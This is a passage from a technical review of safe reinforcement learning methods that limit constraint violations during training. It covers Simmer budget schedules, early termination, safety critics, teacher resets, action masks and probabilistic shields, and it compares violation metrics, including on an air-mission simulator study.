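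PI Simmer had fewer violations than Q Simmer in these runs, but it was given a schedule for raising the budget, while Q Simmer had to learn when to raise it. Sootla and colleagues recommend PI Simmer if a reasonable schedule is available and Q Simmer if the user knows little about the task.

The paper shows violations only as curves over epochs and gives no totals for the three methods, so the violation fraction over all of training is unknown, as is the share of violations that fell in the initial burst. The underlying algorithm is also in some doubt. The paper describes the baseline as PPO, but the experiment list in *Sauté and Simmer RL*, the code that Sootla and colleagues released, gives TRPO for both Simmer experiments on the pendulum.

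The comparison doesn't separate the effect of changing the budget from the effect of having a lower one. An agent that trains with a budget below the target should exceed the target less often even if the budget never changes. A Sauté PPO baseline with a constant low budget would have shown how much the schedule contributes, but Sootla and colleagues did not include one.

### How sensitive the controllers are

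Sootla and colleagues varied one controller setting at a time, again on the basis of curves:

| Controller | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| PI | Smoothing weight τ | Low values (0.001 and 0.005) kept the budget near the schedule, but violations continued throughout. High values (0.995 and 1) led to fewer violations but large early changes in the budget. |
| PI | Proportional gain K_P | Small values worked best, since the budget never has to move far from the schedule. |
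| PI | Integral gain K_I | Large values caused abrupt changes and later pushed the controller to its limit, where it could no longer react to violations. |
| PI | Anti-windup gain K_A | At zero, the proposed change was always beyond the limit and violations increased. Large values weakened the integral term. |
| Q | Learning rate l | Large values worked better, perhaps because the controller forgot outdated experience faster. |
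| Q | Smoothing weight τ | High values worked better, but a value of 1 caused too much switching between neighboring budgets. |
| Q | Threshold δ | A poor choice also caused switching. |

Smoothing makes sense for a constraint on the average, where a single trajectory over budget may be noise, but under an almost-sure constraint that trajectory is a violation. With τ = 0.005, an isolated error of −10 changes the smoothed error by only −0.05, so the controller hardly responds. Sootla and colleagues therefore recommend starting with a large τ, even though it causes abrupt changes early on.

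A user who wants few violations on a new task still has to find suitable settings. Finding them by trial and error takes extra training runs, and if training happens in the real world, any violations in those runs count too. The published violation counts exclude tuning runs.

### Schedules for average-cost constraints

Simmer can also schedule the limit of an average-cost constraint, though the benefit depends on the task. On the pendulum, PPO-Lagrangian with the safety state alone met the limit almost all the time. Adding Simmer reduced violations, but at a budget of 35 the violation rate was about the same. Sootla and colleagues conclude that PI Simmer and Q Simmer can be unnecessary for average constraints in simple environments.

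In Safety Gym, they combined PID-Lagrangian with a fixed schedule that raised the budget every 200 epochs, from 10 to 15, 20 and finally 25. They compared it with PID-Lagrangian at a constant budget of 25, with five random seeds each. The table gives the reward and cost at the end of training, and the cost rate converted to a cost per 1,000-step episode, averaged over all of training:

| Task | Final reward: constant | Final reward: Simmer | Final cost: constant | Final cost: Simmer | Cost per training episode: constant | Cost per training episode: Simmer |
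|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 26.2 | 25.2 | 25.6 | 24.6 | 25.1 | 17.7 |
| PointButton1 | 10.5 | 10.4 | 24.0 | 24.4 | 25.6 | 18.3 |
| PointPush1 | 10.5 | 10.3 | 23.6 | 25.9 | 22.8 | 17.7 |
| CarGoal1 | 27.5 | 24.0 | 22.7 | 25.3 | 25.5 | 17.8 |
| CarButton1 | 1.1 | 1.9 | 25.0 | 26.0 | 25.5 | 18.1 |
| CarPush1 | 6.7 | 8.0 | 19.4 | 17.6 | 20.1 | 14.4 |

On PointGoal1, where a point robot drives to a goal, the cost rate fell 29%, from 0.0251 to 0.0177 per step. But if training spends equal time on each of the four budgets, they average 17.5, which is 30% below 25. PID-Lagrangian kept its costs close to each budget, so the lower budgets account for nearly all of the reduction. The same is roughly true of the other tasks, where the cost rate fell by 22% to 30%.

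The cost rate would therefore have been about as low with a constant budget of 17.5. With the schedule, however, the agent ends with a policy for the full budget of 25. This policy earned 4% less reward than the one with a constant budget on PointGoal1 and 13% less on CarGoal1, but more on CarButton1 and CarPush1. Rewards on PointPush1 varied widely between seeds, with some runs reaching about 15 and others about 5. Sootla and colleagues take this as a sign that some runs got stuck in local maxima and suggest that the task needs a better exploration method.

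Sootla and colleagues also state that Simmer did better than PID-Lagrangian on costs as well as the cost rate. At the end of training, its costs were lower on only two of the six tasks, PointGoal1 and CarPush1, and all the differences were smaller than the standard deviations. The settings also differed on three of the tasks, where they used a larger proportional gain for PID-Lagrangian when it ran with the schedule, including 5 instead of 1 on PointGoal1.

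If the mean cost over training is 17.7, the fraction of trajectories whose cost exceeds 25 could be anywhere from zero to 71%, by Markov's inequality. A schedule that lowers the mean probably also lowers this fraction.

### The first burst and other limits

Sootla and colleagues consider an initial burst of violations inevitable with their approach unless they make further assumptions about the environment. Lowering the starting budget shrinks the burst but does not remove it, because the budget can influence the policy only after the first update. In the first batch, the repeating robot therefore exceeds its target just as often with a budget of 1 as with a budget of 5.

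One such assumption is that a safe policy is already known. *Bi-Level Online Provisioning and Scheduling with Switching Costs and Cross-Level Constraints* (2026) has a two-level structure similar to Simmer's, in which an upper level sets a budget and a lower level learns a policy under it. The agent runs a known safe policy during a warm-up phase, which keeps the early episodes within budget. The lower level also passes its Lagrange multiplier to the upper level to indicate how much a slightly larger budget would be worth, whereas Simmer's controllers use only the costs. The paper proves bounds on lost performance and budget violations, while Simmer has no guarantee.

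Scheduling also takes more training data, because the agent in effect learns a series of policies. In the Safety Gym experiments, an epoch had 53,248 steps, so each budget took about 10.6 million steps and the agent trained for 32 million steps before it reached the target budget. Longer training gives the agent more opportunities to violate the constraint, so a lower violation fraction doesn't necessarily mean fewer violations. For example, a 2% violation rate over 40,000 trajectories gives 800 violations, while 5% over 10,000 gives 500.

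The evidence that Simmer reduces violating trajectories comes from the pendulum, which Sootla and colleagues describe as a rather simple environment. They expect the controllers to remain valid in more complex environments, where they think the main difficulty will be learning the task itself. Later tests have not settled this. OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms* covers Simmer on 14 tasks but reports reward and cost after 10 million steps, not violations during training.

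Simmer's assumption that the task is solvable under every scheduled budget can also fail. In *OmniPiano* (2026), simulated robot hands play the piano under a limit on the power their motors use. Two constrained algorithms, CPO and CUP, trained for 5 million steps with limits of 4.32, 14.4, 43.2 and 144. With the limit at 4.32, both still had mean costs above it at the end of training. CPO played less accurately under the two stricter limits than under the two looser ones, but CUP was least accurate under the loosest limit.

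If a schedule began at 4.32 on such a task, PI Simmer's errors would stay negative and it would tend to lower the budget further, making the task even harder. Q Simmer would be at the bottom of its list and could only stay there or move up, and its reward table penalizes both. A starting budget has to be strict enough to prevent violations but loose enough for the agent to make progress, and the user may not know that range in advance.

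### Starting loose instead

Several later methods change the budget in the opposite direction. *Safety Modulation* (2025) starts with a cost limit above the target d and lowers it linearly:

d′ = (η − (η − 1)·min(e, E)/E)·d.

Here e is the current epoch, E is the number of epochs over which the limit falls, and η is greater than 1. With d = 25, η = 2 and E = 100, the limit starts at 50, falls to 37.5 by epoch 50 and stays at 25 from epoch 100 on. The paper gives two reasons for starting with a loose limit. The critic that predicts costs is inaccurate early in training, so a strict limit may penalize acceptable actions. An agent that settles into a safe region too early also may never explore enough to learn the task well.

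*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) draws a similar schedule from control theory. An untrained policy often has a cost far above the limit d, and a Lagrangian method that tries to close the gap at once changes λ abruptly, which leads to overshoot and repeated violations. The paper's method therefore starts with a limit at the current cost level and lowers it smoothly to d. It deliberately allows costs above d early in training to reduce later swings. *Reinforcement Learning based Constrained Optimal Control* (2025) also moves from weak to strong constraints. Its agents first learn to reach a final state, then to satisfy constraints along the way.

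Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025) warn in *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* that heavy penalties for early violations can trap an agent in a local optimum and keep it from exploring risky regions with high rewards. The repeating robot, for example, could learn to stop immediately under a budget of 1 and then fail to try more repetitions when the budget goes up. Simmer raises the budget gradually to avoid this, but a policy that has almost stopped exploring may not use the increase.

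The choice between a strict and a loose start depends on whether violations during training matter. An early excess is harmless if only the final policy counts, and it may help the agent learn. But if each violation does real harm, a loose start allows violations that a strict start tries to prevent. If the agent's mean cost exactly followed the limit in the *Safety Modulation* example, it would average 37.5 over the first 100 epochs, 50% above the target.

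The benchmark *CRAX* (2026) measures this kind of excess as the average overshoot during training relative to the budget, so the example would score about 0.5 over those epochs. Like the cost rate, this measure is based on mean cost rather than on a count of violating trajectories. On a task where a simulated humanoid must limit its speed, all but one of the constrained methods in the benchmark exceeded the budget during training, although all satisfied it at the end.

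Few of these schedules address limits on single trajectories. *Curriculum Design for Trajectory-Constrained Agent* (2025) notes that two earlier scheduling methods for constrained agents assumed limits on expected cost, and develops one for strict limits on each trajectory. Its main application is shortening the reasoning of language models rather than preventing accidents during training.

A budget can also be spread out within a trajectory. Tomashevskiy divides the remaining budget by the number of steps left and replaces any action whose cost exceeds the result with a safer one. With a budget of 25 and 1,000 steps, the basic threshold starts at 0.025 per step. If touching a hazard has a cost of 1 per step, an agent that has incurred no cost may touch one only in about the last 25 steps. This can prevent violations from the first trajectory on, but only if the agent can predict an action's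 cost before taking it and always has a safe alternative.

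## Other ways to reduce violating trajectories during learning

A budget schedule such as Simmer's cannot prevent violations in the first batch, because an untrained agent has no information about which actions are dangerous. Other methods get some of this information from outside the training run. What a method needs largely determines how well it can prevent the first violations:

| Method | What it needs besides trial and error | Violations at the start of training |
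|---|---|---|
| Early termination | A signal that the agent has broken the limit | As frequent as without it, but smaller |
| Safety critic | Examples of failures | Frequent until the critic has enough examples |
| Teacher with resets | A way to move the agent from dangerous states to safe ones | Rare if the resets are reliable |
| Action mask | Rules for when each action is allowed | Rare once the agent can recognize its situation |
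| Shield | The probabilities of all transitions that matter for safety | Below a chosen probability |

### Ending the trajectory at a violation

Early termination is the simplest method. In *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP*, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021) end a trajectory as soon as its total cost exceeds the budget, and give the agent a final reward r_e, which is negative in their experiments. For tasks without randomness, they prove that the early-terminated task has the same best policy as the constrained task if r_e is low enough. Sauté also replaces the usual reward with a penalty once the budget is exceeded, but it lets the trajectory continue and applies the penalty at every step.

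Termination limits the size of each violation but does not prevent it. Suppose the repeating robot has a budget of 5 and starts out repeating its job with probability 0.9. With or without termination, 53% of its first trajectories reach a sixth repetition. Termination stops these trajectories at a cost of 6, whereas their cost would otherwise average 15. This lowers the mean cost of all trajectories from 9 to 4.2, which is within the budget, although more than half of them still violate the constraint.

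If training lasts for a fixed number of steps, termination can increase the number of violating trajectories. Suppose the budget is zero and an untrained agent usually hits a hazard at about step 50 of a 1,000-step trajectory. A million steps contain 1,000 full trajectories, so at most 1,000 can violate the constraint. If each trajectory ends at the hazard, the same million steps contain about 20,000 violating trajectories. A trajectory ends early only because a violation has occurred, although Sun and colleagues write that their method solves the problem of violations during training.

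Termination does reduce the amount of experience the agent needs, because it doesn't have to learn how to behave after a violation, which an ideal policy never needs to know. But the agent sees only a small region around its starting point, so Sun and colleagues added a recurrent network that summarizes the last few steps to help the policy generalize to unfamiliar states. In a maze with lava, their agent succeeded in 10 of 10 runs on an easy layout and 8 of 10 on a hard one, compared with 3 and 1 for PPO-Lagrangian and 4 and 0 for CPO. These are task success rates, so they do not show how many training trajectories ended in the lava.

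The final reward, r_e, also has to suit the task. Each step in the maze gives a reward of −0.1, so an agent that wanders for all 32 steps without finding the goal ends with a total of −3.2. If r_e were −1, the agent would do better to walk into the lava after five steps, for a total of −1.5. Sun and colleagues used −10 in the maze. In other tasks, they found that lowering r_e made agents more conservative, with slightly less cost and less reward.

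One way to reduce violations in tasks with a cost budget is to end each training trajectory at the first unit of cost, as if the budget were zero. On a car navigation task, this led to lower cost and higher reward than giving the agent its remaining budget as an input. Ending trajectories this early fails when the agent has to incur some cost to do the task. For example, if a hazard encloses the starting point and the budget allows one crossing, an agent whose trajectories end at the hazard never learns what to do on the other side.

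### Ending only the reward

*CaT* (2024), short for "constraints as terminations", introduced a softer version for walking robots. A violation reduces the reward that the agent can still earn, by an amount that depends on how serious the violation is. The method works with standard PPO and needs no cost critic. Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues (2026) apply it in *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations*, where a simulated four-legged robot with an arm reaches for targets under lunar gravity. At each step, they compute

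δ = max over i of [ pᵢ · clip(eᵢ / mᵢ, 0, 1) ],

where eᵢ is the amount by which the robot exceeds limit i, mᵢ is a running estimate of the largest excess seen so far, and pᵢ is a chosen maximum. They then multiply the current reward and all later ones by 1 − δ, as if the trajectory had ended with probability δ.

For example, the robot's speed limit is 0.25 m/s, with p = 0.25. If the largest excess so far is 0.5 m/s and the robot moves at 0.35 m/s, then δ = 0.25 × 0.1/0.5 = 0.05. Ten steps at this speed reduce later rewards to 0.95¹⁰, or 60%, of their normal value. Hard limits have p = 1, so a sufficiently large violation removes all later reward. They cover falls, hard foot impacts and contact with any body part other than the feet.

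The method doesn't guarantee that the robot respects the soft limits, because the robot can gain more from a small violation than it loses. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues tested the trained policy on 5,000 trajectories of 10 seconds each, and compared it with a policy trained without the soft limits:

| Soft limit | Time in violation, all limits | Time in violation, hard limits only |
|---|---|---|
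| Speed of the body | 11.58% | 22.66% |
| Deviation of leg joints from their normal position | 6.45% | 38.60% |
| Foot slippage | 2.52% | 4.27% |
| Knee torque | 0.006% | 13.92% |

These figures do not give the share of violating trajectories. The robot exceeded the speed limit 11.58% of the time, which could mean that every trajectory was too fast for 1.2 seconds, or that about one in nine was too fast throughout. The robot also could not reach every target without some speeding. The farthest targets were 2.5 meters ahead, exactly the distance it can cover in 10 seconds at the speed limit.

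The policy trained with all limits never violated a hard limit in the 5,000 trajectories, so by the rule of three its true rate is probably below 0.06% under those conditions. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues do not report hard violations during training, which lasted about 980 million steps, equivalent to two million full trajectories. They also enforced the soft limits weakly at first, which does no harm in a simulator, and raised p from 5% to 25% over the first 60% of training so that the policy would not become too cautious early on.

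They also found that multiplying the reward can encourage violations. Suppose the robot earns 1 for its task but loses 3 for using too much power, for a total of −2. If it also breaks a hard limit and δ is 1, the total becomes 0, which is better than −2. They therefore made every part of the reward non-negative, for instance by rewarding low power use instead of penalizing high use.

### Predicting failures

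A safety critic estimates the risk of an action before the agent takes it. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar et al., 2020) develops one for agents whose only safety signal is a 1 for a catastrophic failure and a 0 otherwise. The agent samples an action from its policy and rejects it if the estimated probability of failure is above a threshold. In practice, it samples 100 actions and takes the one with the lowest estimate, even if that estimate is above the threshold. The policy update separately limits the estimated failure probability to a chosen value χ.

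The critic deliberately overestimates risk. Its training fits the recorded outcomes, but also raises the estimates for actions the current policy would choose and lowers them for actions already in the data. Actions the agent has rarely tried therefore appear more dangerous. At the start, however, the data come from the current policy, so the two adjustments nearly cancel. If the agent has not failed yet, all recorded outcomes are also 0, as they would be in an environment without danger. Bharadhwaj and colleagues conclude that an agent that learns only from this signal has to fail a few times.

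They prove that, with high probability, each new policy's failure probability is at most χ plus several error terms. One of these terms has the same form as the error term in CPO's guarantee and can be just as large. They also prove that if χ shrinks in proportion to 1/√t, where t is the number of steps so far, the total number of failures grows at most in proportion to √t. Training four times as long at most doubles this bound.

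In Bharadhwaj and colleagues' 2020 experiments, simulated robots avoided traps, pushed blocks and walked without falling. Their method reduced the failure rate by up to 50% compared with earlier safe exploration methods. CPO also got close to zero failures eventually, but took longer. Even with χ set to 0, there were quite a few failures early on because the critic was still inaccurate. After about 500 trajectories, failure rates generally fell below the chosen limits. On the walking task, every method started with a controller that could already keep the robot standing, and the researchers expect theirs to fail without one when stability itself is difficult.

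Data from earlier runs can be used to pretrain the critic. Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested this with a small amount of prior data. They also describe SQRL, a method in which the agent visits both safe and unsafe states in a separate training phase. Pretraining still requires examples of failure, but these can come from a simulator or may already have been recorded on another robot.

### Teachers that reset the agent

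In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction*, Turchetta, Kolobov and colleagues (2020) use an automatic teacher to watch over a learning agent, the student. They compare the teacher to a parent who holds on to a child's bicycle, which can prevent a fall without teaching the child how to balance. The teacher has a set of interventions, each consisting of trigger states and a rule for moving the student from them to a safe state. The teacher doesn't need to know how to do the student's task, but someone has to supply the interventions. A controller such as an aircraft's stall-prevention system could serve as one.

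No violation can occur during training if the trigger states include every unsafe state and every state from which an action can lead directly to an unsafe one. This holds from the first trajectory, however badly the student acts.

A student could learn to rely on these rescues, so the teacher limits them. Let κ be the limit on expected failures in the original task. For intervention i, the teacher sets a limit κᵢ on expected failures and τᵢ on expected rescues. If

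κᵢ + τᵢ ≤ κ,

any policy that satisfies both limits also satisfies the original limit without the teacher. For example, with κ = 0.05, the teacher could allow no failures and 0.05 rescues per trajectory. Even if each rescue would otherwise have been a failure, the policy would stay within the limit. For almost-sure safety κ has to be zero, and then the student's final policy may not need any rescues either.

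The teacher also learns when to switch between interventions by training a series of students, comparing their final performance and adjusting its switching rules. Sootla and colleagues say this is the main difference from Simmer, which adjusts its budget within a single training run without first training a teacher.

Turchetta and colleagues tested the method in 2020 on a game in which the student lands a spacecraft on rugged ground. Both interventions stop the craft and put it back in a safe position if it approaches the ground outside the landing pad or comes down on the pad at a dangerous speed or angle. One keeps it within a narrow region above the pad and the other within a wide one. The table gives averages over ten students:

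| Training | Failures during training | Final policy: successful landings | Final policy: failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow, then wide (learned by the teacher) | 1.6 | 88.4% | 10.5% |
| Narrow only | 1.0 | 72.4% | 30.0% |
| Wide only | 3.4 | 81.4% | 17.6% |
| No teacher | 1,228.8 | 90.1% | 7.9% |

The teacher prevented almost all failures during training, but none of the final policies was almost surely safe. Students with the narrow intervention failed least often during training and most often afterward, because they had seen only a small part of the environment. Students without a teacher failed over a thousand times during training but ended with the safest policies.

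The average of 1.6 excludes failures from developing the teacher. Turchetta and colleagues evaluated each earlier student by running its final policy without interventions, so those runs could end in crashes. These additional failures may be acceptable if the teacher can be reused. Students with noisy sensors averaged 2.95 training failures under the same switching rules, compared with 1,651.9 without a teacher.

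The type of reset matters too. In a second game, the student crossed a frozen lake with holes in the ice. When the teacher always sent the student back to the start, it never explored far enough to reach the goal. When the teacher moved it back one step instead, it found the goal but then stopped improving, apparently because it could recover from mistakes that would have ended the game without the teacher. The best sequence started with the one-step reset and then switched to sending the student back to the start.

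### Rules that exclude actions

An action mask sets the probability of every forbidden action to zero and rescales the rest, so the agent can never choose a forbidden action. In Sudoku, for example, a mask can exclude any number that already appears in the same row or column.

The agent has to know what is on the board to apply such rules. Han, Dastani and Wang (2026), in *Neuro-symbolic Action Masking for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, train a network to infer this from raw input, such as an image of handwritten digits. The user supplies the rule for each action and the constraints that every valid board satisfies. After each step, the agent also receives a label showing whether a violation occurred. The network's output passes through a logical circuit that assigns zero probability to impossible boards, such as one with two numbers in the same cell. The mask is based on the most likely board,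 and PPO trains the masked policy.

Han and colleagues report the violation fraction over all of training, counting every trajectory with at least one forbidden action. One of their baselines, PLPG, uses the softer approach of *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023), which makes an action less likely the more likely it is to be unsafe. These are six of their 16 tasks:

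| Task | PPO | PPO-Lagrangian | PLPG | Han and colleagues' mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku, 2×2 | 14.9% | 0.7% | 5.9% | 0.1% |
| Sudoku, 5×5 | 100% | 100% | 18.3% | 4.3% |
| Placing 10 queens on a chessboard | 100% | 100% | 98.2% | 1.5% |
| Coloring a graph (graph 4) | 100% | 100% | 11.2% | 0.2% |
| Sudoku from images, 2×2 | 60.0% | 25.0% | 16.1% | 6.1% |
| Sudoku from images, 5×5 | 100% | 100% | 53.7% | 2.5% |

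On 14 of the 16 tasks, at least 99.9% of PPO-Lagrangian's training trajectories violated a rule. Much of the difference comes from the information each method receives. PPO-Lagrangian receives a cost when it breaks a rule but has no access to the rule itself. Han and colleagues illustrate this by training both methods on a single forbidden move. PPO-Lagrangian made only that move less likely, while their method inferred that several related moves were also forbidden and made four moves less likely.

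The mask is least reliable early in training, when the network often misreads the board. Violations then fall rapidly to almost zero, so training for longer can lower the violation fraction without preventing any early violations. The method also depends on correct rules, and Han and colleagues leave unknown or incorrect constraints to future work.

Checking one action at a time isn't always enough. On an empty 4×4 chessboard, a queen in the corner attacks no other queen, so a mask allows it. But no solution to the four-queens problem has a queen in a corner, so the agent will run out of legal squares before it has placed all four. To avoid this, a method has to consider what can happen after the next action.

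### Shields computed from a model

A shield blocks actions based on their long-term consequences, which it usually calculates from a model of the environment before training starts. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) introduced a shield that accounts for the probability of reaching an unsafe state, and tested it on Pac-Man and service robots. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) points out that this shield has no formal guarantee and can allow violations in practice. It presents a shield that guarantees that the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most p.

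It first calculates β(s), the lowest probability of failure that any policy can achieve from state s. For an unsafe state, β is 1. For any other state,

β(s) = min over a of Σ P(s, a, s′) × β(s′),

where P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′. The shield uses a value slightly above the exact β, because an estimate that was too low would invalidate the guarantee.

Each state also gets a safety level q, which is the probability of failure that the agent may still accept. It works like Sauté's safety state but measures probability instead of cost. It starts at p. When the agent chooses an action, it also chooses a level q(s′) for each possible next state, subject to two conditions:

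Σ P(s, a, s′) × q(s′) ≤ q and q(s′) ≥ β(s′).

Suppose a robot has q = 0.05 and is considering a shortcut that leads to a clear path with probability 0.9 and to a ledge with probability 0.1. The clear path has β = 0, but even the best policy falls from the ledge with probability 0.3, so the ledge uses up at least 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 of the allowed probability. The robot can take the shortcut and assign the remaining 0.02 to the clear path, which gives that path a level of 0.02/0.9 ≈ 0.022. If even the best policy fell from the ledge with probability 0.6, the shortcut would use at least 0.06, which is more than q, so the shield would not let the robot take it every time. The robot could still take it with probability 5/6 and choose a risk-free action otherwise.

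Every policy that acts through the shield has a failure probability of at most p, including the random policy at the start of training, so the shield can prevent an initial burst of violations. With p = 0, the agent can only take actions that lead to states with β = 0, so every training trajectory is almost surely safe. A positive p still allows some violations. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues set p to 0.01 in a Pac-Man game and trained for 500,000 steps, with up to 1,000 steps per trajectory. If every trajectory ran to full length, there would be 500 trajectories, and the guarantee would allow an average of five failures.

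The same shield can enforce a budget if the state includes the cost so far and every state above the budget counts as unsafe. In one experiment, an agent filled a video buffer at a fast or slow rate and was allowed at most 20 fast actions in 40 steps. With p = 0.001 and 25,000 training steps (625 trajectories), the guarantee allows about 0.6 violations on average.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compared shielded PPO with plain PPO, PPO-Lagrangian and CPO on six tasks. The shielded agent stayed within its limit throughout training and achieved high rewards. PPO-Lagrangian and CPO seemed to learn the constraint, but neither earned a high reward on every task. The shield usually slowed learning slightly compared with plain PPO. On two tasks with a bridge over lava, it slowed learning considerably because the agent had to find a safe route instead of the direct one.

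The guarantee requires a correct model of every transition that affects safety, but the model can leave out the rest of the environment. In Pac-Man, the model ignored the coins but still had more than 100,000 states. If the model has to be learned first, violations can occur while the agent collects the data. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues note that this phase can also be free of violations, but only with a known policy that stays safe even when it occasionally takes random actions.

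### Shields without a complete model

Several recent methods try to avoid needing a complete model. *ProSh* (2025) replaces it with a learned critic that estimates the risk of actions. Its guarantee during training depends on the critic's accuracy, and its theoretical results focus on environments without randomness. The paper suggests using a safety margin that adapts to the critic's accuracy to ensure safety early in training, but leaves this to future work.

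*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia et al., 2026) uses logical rules to estimate the risk of a single step, then trains a critic on these estimates to predict how likely a whole sequence of actions is to finish safely. On navigation tasks, this made training considerably safer than checking each step separately, with similar task performance. Unlike a critic that learns only from failures, this one can learn about danger from the rules before any failure occurs, but someone has to write those rules.

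*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) estimates the transition probabilities while the agent explores and computes the shield from these estimates. This requires deciding when to recompute the shield and how to balance exploration against safety. A simple count of past outcomes would give a transition that has never occurred a probability of zero, so the shield would not guard against it. Allowing for unseen transitions makes the shield safer, but the shield then blocks some of the exploration that would improve the estimates.

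## Comparing methods by their violations during training

The way violations are measured can change which of two methods ranks as safer during training. Five measures are common: the number of violating trajectories per epoch, the fraction of trajectories that violate constraints over all of training, the mean cost per trajectory, the cost rate per step, and the maximum cost of any trajectory.

### Two methods that swap places

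The costs in this table are invented. Each method trains for two epochs of five trajectories, with 1,000 steps per trajectory and a budget of 25.

| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Costs in epoch 1 | 10, 5, 120, 0, 15 | 30, 28, 26, 10, 6 |
| Costs in epoch 2 | 10, 20, 5, 10, 5 | 27, 5, 8, 4, 6 |
| Violating trajectories per epoch | 1, then 0 | 3, then 1 |
| Violation fraction | 10% | 40% |
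| Mean cost | 20 | 15 |
| Cost rate | 0.020 | 0.015 |
| Maximum cost | 120 | 30 |

Method B has a lower mean cost, cost rate and maximum cost than Method A, but four times as many violating trajectories. Method B is better if harm grows with cost, as with wear on a joint. Method A is better if every violation does the same harm, as when a delivery robot's battery runs out and someone has to collect it, however far it still had to go.

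Mean cost and cost rate can also rank methods differently if trajectories differ in length. If Method B's trajectories averaged only 600 steps, its cost rate would be 15/600 = 0.025, higher than Method A's, although its mean cost would still be lower.

The same kind of swap occurs in real results. Moghimi and Ávila Pires tested three versions of their agent on PointCircle2, a Safety-Gymnasium task, with a budget of 25. The version trained only for that budget had a mean cost of 4.1 and went over budget in 6.7% of runs. The version trained with random starting budgets had a higher mean cost, 5.0, but went over in 0.2% of runs. The third version, which had a limit on the mean cost, also went over in 0.2% of runs, but its over-budget runs had an average cost of 300, compared with 26 for the version trained with random budgets. These are tests of finished policies, but the same discrepancies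 can arise during training.

### Seven learners in a mission simulator

The air mission study by Bagci and colleagues gives complete violation counts for training. Each trajectory is one simulated mission in which the agent makes a single decision, choosing among 8,640 plans that combine routes, weapons and timing. A mission violates a limit if a crewed aircraft is lost, returns with less than 15% of its fuel or flies through closed airspace. Since every violation has a cost of 1, the 5% cap on the mean cost is a chance constraint, not an almost-sure one.

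Bagci and colleagues trained seven learners with three random seeds each, running each seed for 8,000 missions. FOCOPS is a simpler relative of CPO, and ASCPO limits an upper bound on the cost instead of the mean cost. In the table, "with mask" means the learner cannot choose an attack route planned through closed airspace, and "at the end" refers to the last 1,000 missions. Each cell gives results for seeds 0, 1 and 2.

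| Learner | Violation fraction, all of training | Missions deferred at the end | Reward at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 34.5%, 37.8%, 54.1% | 1.3%, 0.4%, 1.0% | 0.675, 0.656, 0.653 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 11.5%, 13.7%, 17.7% | 41.5%, 20.6%, 19.5% | 0.522, 0.593, 0.575 |
| PPO-Lagrangian with mask | 9.8%, 10.6%, 14.2% | 39.1%, 17.1%, 7.3% | 0.530, 0.587, 0.554 |
| CPO | 8.4%, 7.3%, 12.0% | 63.4%, 45.4%, 70.8% | 0.451, 0.504, 0.428 |
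| FOCOPS | 7.1%, 7.5%, 6.7% | 58.5%, 40.9%, 68.4% | 0.463, 0.521, 0.433 |
| ASCPO | 20.5%, 17.0%, 25.4% | 81.8%, 86.4%, 81.4% | 0.330, 0.337, 0.351 |
| HardNet-PPO | 4.2%, 4.0%, 4.1% | 40.2%, 4.7%, 40.6% | 0.544, 0.611, 0.545 |

Plain PPO has so many violations partly because its reward contains no penalty for entering closed airspace. In tests after training, these entries made up 1,000 of its 1,325 violations. ASCPO did not learn in this setting, and its policy stayed close to random. Bagci and colleagues did not isolate the cause of this failure, but they caution that ASCPO was designed for tasks with many steps.

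HardNet-PPO is the paper's own method. Five classifiers, trained on all missions flown so far, predict how likely each plan is to violate a limit. The agent may choose a plan only if all five predictions are at most 5%. An extra network layer, HardNet, masks every other plan, and ordinary PPO trains the policy behind it. Standing down, which keeps the attack aircraft from launching, is always allowed and is the only plan allowed at the start.

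An agent that flew only approved plans would never find out whether the others are safe. HardNet-PPO therefore explores, but within a ration. If the agent has flown n missions in a scenario and v of them violated a limit, it may choose a plan that the classifiers have not approved only while

v < 0.05 × (n + 1).

If the first mission is a violation, then v = 1 and the condition fails until n reaches 20, so the agent must fly the next 19 missions with approved plans. This rule applies to the first 6,000 missions. The agent does not explore in the last 2,000, and the results are used to check the classifiers and, if necessary, tighten the 5% threshold.

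In the first 6,000 missions, the violation fraction was between 5.0% and 5.3% in every scenario and seed, as expected from the ration. It fell to between 0.6% and 1.6% in the last 2,000. The overall figure of about 4% is therefore largely a result of the chosen ration. A stricter ration would lower it but leave the agent with less to learn from.

HardNet-PPO also has the mask for closed airspace, which most of the other learners lack, but the mask accounts for only a small part of its advantage. Across the three seeds combined, adding the mask to PPO-Lagrangian lowered the violation fraction from 14.3% to 11.6%, while HardNet-PPO's was 4.1%.

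### How declining to act lowers the count

An agent can reduce its violations by attacking more safely or less often. Bagci and colleagues count a mission as deferred if the aircraft do not go through with the attack. In seed 0, PPO-Lagrangian, its masked version and HardNet-PPO each deferred about 40% of missions by the end of training, CPO and FOCOPS each deferred about 60%, and plain PPO deferred almost none.

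If an agent violates a limit in 10% of its attacks and never defers, its violation fraction is 10%. If it then defers in 40% of missions, the fraction falls to 6%, although each attack is still as likely to violate the limit.

Dividing violations by the number of missions that went ahead removes much of this effect. In the last 1,000 missions of seed 0, PPO-Lagrangian had a violation fraction of 5.8%. If all the violations happened in the 58.5% of missions that went ahead, the rate among those missions was 9.9%. The same calculation raises plain PPO's rate only from 29.8% to 30.2%. PPO-Lagrangian was therefore still safer than plain PPO in the missions that went ahead, but by a factor of about three instead of five.

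This correction reverses the order of FOCOPS and HardNet-PPO. FOCOPS violated constraints in a smaller share of those 1,000 missions (1.4% versus 1.7%) but in a larger share of the missions that went ahead (3.4% versus 2.8%). With only 14 and 17 violations, neither difference is large enough to rank the two methods.

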